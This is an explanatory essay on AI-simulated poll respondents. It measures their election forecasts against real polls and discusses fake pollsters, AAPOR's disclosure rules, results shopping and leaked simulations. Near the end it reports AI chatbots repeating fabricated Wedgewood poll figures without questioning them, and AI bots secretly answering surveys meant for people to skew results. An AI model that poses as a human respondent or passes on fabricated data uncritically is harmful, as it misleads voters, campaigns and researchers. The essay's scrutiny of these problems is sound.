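When a language model reproduces an old result, it may be repeating something from its training text. Verasight makes this point about tests such as the one in Argyle and colleagues' 2023 paper, in which simulated respondents matched the vote choices of real participants in the 2012 to 2020 American National Election Studies 90% of the time. By then, many articles had described how different types of Americans voted in most of those elections. Predicting that everyone would vote for their own party would probably have scored well too.

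Suppose a state voted Republican by 8 points in 2024 and by 2 points in 2026. A model that repeats a memorized 2024 result will score perfectly in a backtest (a test on past events) but miss the 2026 result by 6 points. The backtest can't distinguish this model from one that can predict how voters will react to new circumstances.

Training on an election's results doesn't guarantee an accurate simulation, however. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the first two of which were presumably in the models' training data. The more detail a language model had written into the voters' profiles, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic in the 2024 simulation. Results for the two earlier elections also shifted left.

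Researchers can make sure a model hasn't memorized the results by testing it on ones released after its training ended, as Vivalt did. But researchers who already know the result can still choose the prompt or weighting that fits it best. Jamie Cummins created 252 versions of one simulated sample, which shows how many options they have. Committing to a forecast before the result is known prevents both problems.

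Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots who would win. After reading polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would take both the House and the Senate. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. This was one informal trial, and the chatbots forecast the result directly, without simulating voters. But a simulation whose agents read the news could also get much of its accuracy from polls. Morris and colleagues note that models can train on thousands of published polls about Trump.

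*PoSSUM* (2025) describes a way to collect new information without interviews. During the 2024 presidential campaign, language models read the posts of real social media users and inferred how each would answer a survey. The method can in principle detect a change in opinion because its evidence comes from people during the campaign, but it depends on what they choose to post.

### Aaru's forecasts in 2024

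Aaru published its forecasts for the 2024 presidential election before the vote, while most of its competitors' accuracy claims are not based on forecasts published in advance. It simulated at least a thousand voters in each of several important states and gave them access to news up to midnight on the Sunday before the vote. On 2 November it gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning. Nate Silver, whose forecast relies on polls of people, gave her 48.2% the same day.

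Trump won, so Silver's forecast was slightly better. Silver had given him a 51.8% chance of winning and Aaru had given him 49.5%, a ratio of 1.05. One election with a ratio that close to 1 is almost no evidence about which method is better. Aaru's agents were also reading news while the polls showed a very close race, so their near-even forecast could have come from those polls.

Aaru's state forecasts provide a little more evidence about its accuracy. Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024) lists its odds in the seven battleground states. Aaru favored Trump in Arizona (73.3%), North Carolina (62.1%) and Georgia (61.8%), and Harris in Michigan (63.3%), Nevada (53.4%), Pennsylvania (52.4%) and Wisconsin (50.9%). Trump won all seven. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average of the squared gaps between each probability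 and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Aaru scored 0.23 across the seven states, and giving both candidates 50% in every state would have scored 0.25.

Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It was confident that Republicans would win in Montana and Nebraska, and they did. It gave Sherrod Brown of Ohio a 54.2% chance of winning, but he lost. In September, as Albergotti reported, Aaru had projected that Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points. She lost it by about 1.5 points, so the projection was off by nearly 6 points, though some opinions may have changed after September.

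The firm's most impressive claim is that it predicted George Latimer's win over Jamaal Bowman in a June 2024 Democratic primary in New York to within 371 votes. Albergotti's article appeared three months after the vote. As with Aaru's reruns of customers' surveys, one success is weak evidence without a list of the failures.

Semafor argued that Aaru only needed to match polls, because it was faster and cheaper. That is a reasonable standard for a customer, and Aaru's national forecast roughly met it in 2024, but meeting it repeatedly would be much more convincing. Axios reported that Republican campaigns were using Aaru in 2026, and they may know how well it did, but Aaru does not appear to have published a forecast for that year's midterms.

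### Verasight's 14 Senate races

The most detailed public test in 2026 came from Verasight, in a report by Morris, Benjamin Leff and Enns. They extended their earlier national system to the states and tested it on 14 competitive Senate races. They began with a table of 21 million types of people, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. From this they drew 1,000 profiles per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate the probabilities for each simulated person's vote.

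They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The benchmark was the vote count the New York Times reported on 5 November, two days after the election. All errors in the table refer to the margin between the two parties.

| Measure | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
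| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error apart from that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so the third row for the simulation is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0. The lean explains about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods. With the lean removed, the simulation was less than a point worse than the other method at distinguishing strong Democratic states from weak ones.

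Turnout may explain much of the lean. According to Morris (2026), people who voted in 2024 chose Trump by 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5. In a survey of 2026 voters, Harris voters chose Democrats for the House by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters chose Republicans by 91% to 7%. At those rates, Democrats would lead by about 10 points in an electorate that had backed Harris by 5, but by about 4 in the 2024 electorate. Both figures exclude people who didn't vote in 2024. A simulation whose voters were too much like those of 2024 could thus lean Republican by nearly 6 points even if it predicted every individual's choice correctly.

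The model also seems to have been wrong about people. Verasight compared the model's results for groups of voters with the Voter Poll, a large survey of the electorate that CNN published. The simulated differences between groups correlated at 0.79 with the real ones, and most went in the right direction, but they were too small. Verasight had again asked for probabilities, which probably made the groups look more alike. Smith found that Pew's digital twins exaggerated such differences.

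The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A model can predict little from their party or last vote. Interviews were much more accurate for people who hadn't voted in 2024, at least in the House race. In Morris's final poll, they favored the Democrats by 70% to 22%, and the Voter Poll found 71% to 25%.

Verasight, whose business is human surveys, advertises that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the 2026 House vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4. It also supplied much of the data for the Voter Poll, which Verasight and Morris used as a check, so that check was not fully independent of them. That overlap doesn't affect the comparison with the vote count.

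### How much 14 races can show

The difference in winners called is too small to show which method is better, because two methods that disagreed about only one race would end up one apart. Counting winners also ignores how far off each forecast was. A forecast that a Democrat will win by 1 point counts as correct if she wins by 12, while a forecast that she will lose by 1 counts as wrong if she wins by 1.

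The RMSE uses the size of each miss, but 14 races is still a small sample. If the errors were independent, chance would typically move an RMSE of 8.3 by about 1.5 points. Both methods were tested on the same races, so they had some of that luck in common, but a gap of 1.9 points still isn't decisive.

The errors weren't independent either. Nearly half of the simulation's squared error came from its average lean, which affected all the states together. If that means a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors in any two races, the earlier formula for shared errors gives

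14 / (1 + 13 × 0.47) ≈ 2

The 14 races show clearly that the simulation leaned too far Republican in 2026, but not that it would in another year. They provide about as much evidence of its usual lean as two independent races would. In 2020, when polls underestimated Trump's support, a simulation with a Republican lean might have been more accurate.

The use of preliminary returns matters less. If the final counts improved the Democratic margin by 1 point in every state, the simulation's RMSE would rise to 9.0 and the polls' to 7.0, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Late votes could still change the winner in a very close race, which would also change the count of 9 against 10.

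The test also covers only one model and one design, so it is limited as evidence about the whole industry. But Verasight has good reason to call elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulation, since voters choose between two parties, most are loyal, and past results are available for every state. For a race that nobody polls, a simulation with a typical error of 8 points might still be useful if it beats an even cheaper forecast based on past votes and the national mood.

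### A simulated forecast of the House vote

A different simulation erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) used it to forecast the House elections for a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics*. According to *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026), all the forecasters in the issue expected the Democrats to win the House, but most expected the Republicans to win the Senate narrowly. The Democrats won it 56 to 44.

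Jonaitis and colleagues drew on research into the mental steps people take when answering a survey, such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgment. They gave each simulated voter a biography and memories of important events, and gave some of them news. The model then worked in stages through whether the person would vote and for whom. They ran this for one week of the campaign and used MRP to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

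The simulated voters gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A simpler version that used only demographic profiles was less favorable to the Democrats. The researchers also randomly assigned simulated voters either to form a judgment from news or to answer from memory. The news group favored the Democrats by more, though the difference was very uncertain.

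Before the election, the 10-point gap with the polls looked like a serious error, and Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent problem. The result fell about halfway between the polls and the simulation. The day after the election, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that the Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by roughly 13 points. By 13 November, Morris put the margin at about 14 points.

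| Forecast or poll | Democratic lead | Error if the result is 13 | Error if the result is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 18.7 | +5.7 | +4.7 |
| Polling average at the time | 8.7 | −4.3 | −5.3 |
| Silver Bulletin's final polling average | 8.9 | −4.1 | −5.1 |
| Final Strength In Numbers poll | 12 | −1 | −2 |
| AtlasIntel's final poll | 14.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |

The simulation is more accurate than the polling average it was compared with only if the final margin is above 13.7 points. Calling this a draw seems fair. The comparison covers one national number from one week, and Jonaitis and colleagues don't claim that it establishes the method's accuracy.

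In the same year, one simulation was about 6 points too Republican in Senate races and the other about 5 points too Democratic in the House vote. These opposite errors also make it harder to correct for bias. The biographies may account for part of the difference, since *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* also reports that richer AI-written profiles moved results to the left. Verasight instead tied its profiles to the 2024 result.

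### The polls in 2026

Human polls also performed poorly in 2026. In a review for Pew, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) compared the final polling averages with unofficial counts in 27 Senate and governor races and the national House vote. The polls got the direction of the election right. They found deep dissatisfaction with Trump and much more enthusiasm among Democrats, and indicated that Democrats would probably win the House and might gain enough seats to win the Senate. But they generally understated the Democrats' advantage, particularly in Texas and Georgia.

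Morris estimates that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. That makes 2026 the fourth-worst year in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. In Rothschild's headline, 2016 is a smaller miss than 2026 because he compares only the national vote, while Morris also includes individual races.

Pollsters varied widely in accuracy. Stevenson (2026) checked the final polls of five organizations in six close Senate races in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*. The New York Times/Siena poll missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points and AtlasIntel by 2.4, but Emerson missed by 7.2 in the four races it polled. Verasight's simulation missed by an average of nearly 7 points, assuming its errors roughly follow a bell curve. That is close to Emerson's average and much worse than the best pollsters', although the simulation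 covered more races and stopped five weeks earlier.

Morris blames most of the polling miss on turnout models, the rules pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual result. They had also backed Harris by 5.2 points in 2024, almost exactly as the real electorate had. If he is right, most of the error came from the pollsters' modeling rather than their interviews, which supports both Recht's complaint about modeling and the pollsters' case for interviews.

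Morris could be partly wrong. He acknowledges that his check wouldn't detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. The right filter, "definitely vote", is also easier to identify in hindsight, and it could mislead pollsters in another year.

### Opinions that nobody counts

Turnout errors matter much less outside elections, because a poll or simulation of all adults about maternal health doesn't depend on predicting who will vote. The 2026 misses are therefore a poor guide to how far off either would be on an issue.

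A good election record wouldn't show that simulations are accurate on other questions either. Aaru could forecast every Senate race correctly and still be wrong that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem. A Senate forecast can start from the last election and each voter's party. The maternal health question has no previous national vote to start from, its answer depends heavily on the wording, and there will never be a national count to check it against.

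Researchers can still record predictions for such questions in advance and compare them with survey results. Verasight has done this for several questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet published its results when the Senate report came out. This prevents the model from repeating memorized answers, but the benchmark survey will again have errors of its own.

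## What a simulated finding does to public knowledge, and whether a label is enough

A wrong figure about the public's view of maternal mortality can circulate indefinitely because there is no national count to check it against. It could do harm if readers take it for the public's view, advocates cite it as a mandate, politicians and donors act on it, or later polls and AI models incorporate it.

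The maternal health figures were used in the first two ways. The Arkansas edition of Axios reported what "88% of Americans" recognize, and Heartland Forward claimed a national mandate. Neither example shows whether readers believed the figures or whether any legislator acted on them. Better evidence about the later steps comes from two frauds in 2026, in which people invented polls outright.

### Two invented pollsters

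The frauds came from Median Strategies, the sham firm that confessed in August, and Wedgewood Polls, which confessed in October. Neither is known to have used AI to produce its numbers. But as with Aaru's figures, nobody had answered any questions, and most readers had no way to tell. The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, because a model's estimate can be right for good reasons, unlike an invented number, which can be right only by luck or copying.

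Median's Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. Bass's campaign promoted it as a sign of momentum. According to *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the campaign later deleted its post but defended itself by saying that several news outlets had covered the poll. The campaign and the outlets could thus each treat the other's interest as a reason to trust the number. The major polling averages left Median's polls out because the firm hadn't published basic information about itself and didn't answer questions.

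Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, explain that when 50+1 asked who was behind Wedgewood, the firm gave two names. 50+1 reviewed the firm's methodology statement and confirmed that one of the two people had worked in polling. Wedgewood also raised money for crowd-funded polls. On 15 October it gave 50+1 what it presented as raw survey data. The site investigated and asked for comment five days later, and Wedgewood publicly admitted the fabrication. Shmilovitz (2026), in *‘It killed us’*, reports that The New York Times removed 15 of Wedgewood's surveys and the election site Decision Desk HQ removed 17.

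The two cases show how much disclosure depends on honesty. Asking about methods stopped a firm that didn't reply, but not one that prepared plausible answers. Wedgewood confessed only after outsiders had its data to examine.

### Donors, candidates and voters

Mallory McMorrow, who sought the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Michigan, says Wedgewood's false numbers drove away donors and contributed to her withdrawal. The firm's June survey had put her support in single digits, according to *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal* (Jackson, 2026). Her account is the most direct testimony that a figure with no respondents changed a campaign. But *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (Raw Story, 2026) notes that Wedgewood was one of several firms showing her far behind. If five real polls had put a candidate at 14% and a fake one at 8%, the fake poll would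 have lowered the average only to 13%. It could still have done more damage than a one-point drop suggests, because "single digits" is a memorable headline and donors may not look at averages.

Median's Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the primary for governor, when 50+1's average of other polls had her ahead by 20. Anyone faking a poll has a reason to stay close to the real ones, since an odd result attracts questions. A fake result close to the real ones does less harm, but that harm is hard to measure. Simulated voters given news about the polls may also produce figures close to the consensus. On a subject with few other polls, there is no consensus to limit or expose an error.

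Real polls affect how people see a race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the last eight public polls in Michigan had Abdul El-Sayed leading Haley Stevens by double digits, and that this shaped perceptions of the contest, although Stevens never believed she was that far behind. The Democratic strategist Lis Smith told the newspaper that by 2028 every candidate would have a "cooked poll factory". These accounts concern the behavior of campaigns and reporters, and don't establish that a published percentage changes what people think about an issue such as paid leave.

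Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, worries that political leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer back to the public, so that the resulting picture of opinion has "at its core artificiality" (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas 2026). For that to happen, leaders would have to rely on a simulation that is wrong, and people would then have to follow them. Both steps are plausible, but she offers this as a concern, not a finding.

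Weatherby and Recht also predicted a loss of trust in polls. The pollsters' association AAPOR seemed to fear the same thing after Median's confession, when its president, Mary Losch, asked people not to "conflate fraudulent activity like this with legitimate election polling" (AAPOR, 2026). After Wedgewood's confession, the Federal Communications Commission warned broadcasters against airing such data, according to 710 WOR's *Second Polling Firm Admits To Fabricating Data* (2026). Both reactions show that a fake poll can damage pollsters who had nothing to do with it, though neither measures how much trust polls lost.

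### AI systems that repeat the numbers

The final kind of harm is the best measured. In March, 50+1 warned of a feedback loop between simulations and polls. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) provides evidence about one part of that loop. Innovating for the Public Good, with the consultancy Dewey Square Group, had been asking seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google Search, common voter questions about 63 races. When Wedgewood confessed, the researchers searched the 151,872 answers they had collected since 24 July and found that 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll.

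That is only about one answer in 175, but the figures appeared in answers about 15 of the 63 races. Of 122 answers about Georgia's races, 34 called Wedgewood's poll the most recent one, and none that the group reviewed questioned the pollster. No answer cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited sites that collect polls, including 481 that cited 270toWin, so a reader who checked the source would have found a more familiar name than Wedgewood's. Copilot repeated the figures 298 times and Gemini 13 times, which suggests that a company's choice of sources or safeguards can make a large difference.

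These systems probably looked the numbers up rather than learning them in training, but that is enough to contaminate a simulation whose agents read the news. One Verasight system shifted its totals halfway towards a model's own researched estimate, so a 10-point error in that estimate would move the published result by 5 points. The other half of the loop, in which simulated figures enter real polls and distort them, is still mostly hypothetical. Some samples do mix real and simulated respondents, but the most important polling averages have tried to exclude them.

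### Do readers discount what AI produced?

Labels would prevent much of this harm if people gave less weight to a figure once they knew that AI had produced it, but a related experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes how 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label didn't reduce that effect.

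A label may matter more for poll figures. A good argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so readers had little reason to care about the label. A percentage is persuasive only if it is connected to what people think, so a reader who learns that nobody was asked has reason to doubt it. In a closer test, participants would see the same 88% presented as a poll, as findings by an "AI simulation research firm", or as a computer's estimate made without interviews. They would then say how many people they thought the researchers had questioned and what share of Americans they believed held the view. The first answer would show whether they understood the label, and the second would show whether it mattered to them.

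### AAPOR's new code

AAPOR rewrote its rules in the same months as the dispute. AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), dated March, already reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for research on people, so the New York Times essay didn't prompt the change. Members adopted the amended code in June. According to AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), those words imply that the data come primarily from human respondents, and "should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence". The code defines respondents as human and requires studies of public opinion to identify any AI-generated cases.

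The code also lists what researchers must disclose when they release results. The table applies some of the main items to the maternal health figures.

| What the code requires | Axios, after its correction | Heartland Forward's release and results sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated cases | Describes Aaru as an "AI simulation research firm" | Mention simulation near the end |
| Don't call them a poll or survey | Uses "findings" | Use "poll" and "respondents" |
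| Give the number of human responses | Not given | Not given |
| Give the exact question wording | Not given | Not given |
| Explain how the responses were generated | Not given | General description, with no language model named |
| Explain how researchers checked the AI's output | Not given | The sheet only calls the data "exceptionally accurate" |

This code wasn't yet in force in March, so it would be unfair to accuse anyone of breaking it then. It also governs researchers, not reporters, and AAPOR can't compel firms outside its membership to follow it. But it shows what information was missing. The most useful item for an ordinary reader is the number of human responses, because it would have been zero, which is very hard to misunderstand.

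Axios's label doesn't make clear that Aaru interviewed nobody. It describes the company, but readers need to know what the company did for this study, because a research firm that specializes in simulation might also interview people. Axios could have written that Aaru "used AI to estimate the answers and interviewed nobody", which takes only a few more words.

The code's rule on misrepresentation would have helped more. Researchers must correct clients and sponsors who misrepresent their data, and if the mistake was public, the correction must appear somewhere as similar as possible to where the mistake was made. A member firm in Aaru's position would therefore have to object publicly when a client called its simulation a poll. Heartland Forward still called the simulation a poll on its website in August.

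The code is less clear about mixed samples, because it doesn't specify what percentage of the respondents must be human for a survey to count as a poll. If "poll" means that the data come *primarily* from people, the Public Sentiment Institute's survey, whose sample was 77% human, could apparently still be called a poll as long as readers were told that some of the respondents weren't human.

### A label, a reserved word, or neither

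One view is that a clear label is enough, since people read weather and election forecasts without mistaking them for measurements, and a ban on publishing simulated figures would also suppress the accurate ones. In May, an AAPOR task force led by David Rothschild of Microsoft Research and Jenny Marlar of Gallup proposed three required disclosures for any AI-assisted survey: what the AI did, how many people responded, and how researchers checked the work. But Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) don't think disclosure makes every use acceptable. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, they see "particularly serious validity and disclosure risks" when researchers use synthetic responses for more than clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work or exploration.

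Labels get lost as findings are repeated. The Arkansas edition of Axios, for example, repeated the 88% figure without the description of Aaru's method. Even a note that includes everything AAPOR asks for doesn't help someone who sees only the number in a later story, a speech or a chatbot's answer.

AAPOR's restriction on the word "poll" is harder to lose than a note at the end, because it affects the main text. It would have changed the title of Heartland Forward's sheet. But the Arkansas story would have been misleading even without the word, because it stated what "88% of Americans" recognize.

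A stricter position is that nobody should publish such figures as public opinion. Gallup follows a version of this rule, keeping simulated responses out of its published population estimates. Marlar and Ritter write that human and simulated responses are "not interchangeable" and acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust. An academic paper, *Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, goes further, arguing that if researchers replace human answers entirely with AI ones, the field risks "a form of epistemic collapse" because it loses its connection to the people it describes.

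The strict position seems right about the wording but too broad if it rules out publishing the estimate in any form. It is honest to write "Aaru's model predicts that 88% of Americans would call maternal mortality a serious problem," and the prediction may be correct. This wording also protects readers better than a footnote because the qualification is in the verb. A reporter who shortened it to "88% of Americans say" would be making an error that an editor could catch, not just leaving out a detail. An advocacy group would find the sentence much less useful as proof of a mandate, which is reasonable because a prediction doesn't prove one.

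Labeling doesn't work if the publisher lies, and an accurate label on the simulated part of a sample doesn't guarantee that the rest is real. The Public Sentiment Institute disclosed its 114 AI agents in March. Later, 50+1 permanently banned the firm and removed all its polls because the firm had admitted fabricating vote choices for some respondents.

### Simulations that campaigns keep to themselves

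A public label has no effect when a campaign keeps its simulation private. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance for that case. The paper is about simulated focus groups, which imitate the small, guided discussions that parties use to hear how voters talk about an issue. Its decision matrix has three considerations: the purpose of the exercise, the damage if the result is wrong, and how firmly the simulation is based on data about actual voters.

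The first consideration is the party's purpose. If the party wants to learn how people form and defend their views in conversation, Claudio Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation at any level of risk because, they say, simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, the choice depends on the other two considerations. A strategist may ask a chatbot to play a few generic voters when brainstorming, because a bad idea does little harm at that stage. As the stakes rise, the simulation needs better data. At the highest stakes, the party may use it to choose what to test, but needs to check the result with people before acting on it. Novelli gave Karpas the example of a party deciding whether to enter an alliance. He thinks that decision should never rest on a simulated group.

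This advice is sensible and fits the evidence that models are better at comparing messages than at estimating levels of opinion. But it relies on strategists to judge the risk honestly, and they may be the people who most want a quick answer. The paper also describes the temptation of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position.

A rough calculation shows how easy that could be. Suppose true support for a proposal is 45%, and different reasonable settings produce simulated results that scatter around 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any one run has about a 16% chance of showing a majority in favor. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is

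1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Lam and colleagues paid half a cent per questionnaire for their cheapest method. At that price, ten runs of 1,000 simulated voters would cost $50. Ten surveys of people at $20,000 each would cost $200,000, and someone in the party would probably ask about the nine that weren't used. AAPOR's code forbids researchers from knowingly choosing methods that give misleading results, but its list of disclosures doesn't explicitly include discarded runs. A party could protect itself by fixing the settings in advance and letting rival factions see every result.

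Private results can also leak. Novelli and colleagues mention that people in Britain's Labour Party have sometimes leaked focus-group findings selectively to influence internal debates. Newspapers could report a leaked simulation as "internal polling". AAPOR's code requires researchers to give clients the same basic disclosures as the public, but whoever leaks the result can leave them out.

### AI answers hidden in human surveys

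AI programs that secretly answer surveys meant for people are a separate threat. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows* reports Sean Westwood's estimate that 10 to 52 such answers could have reversed the leader in polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. If one candidate led by 495 respondents to 485, for example, 11 false answers for the other would be enough. Such answers may still be rare. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarizes research by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, in which AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than ten, and they would not necessarily all favor the same candidate. Makers of simulations can use this threat to argue that an openly artificial respondent is better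 than a disguised one, and that a contaminated opt-in survey is a poor standard to judge simulations by. The threat also helps pollsters such as Pew Research Center that choose their respondents from postal addresses, because confirmed human answers become more valuable as fake ones become easier to produce. It is a problem for any simulation built on opt-in surveys, because its makers could be training a model to imitate the answers of other models.
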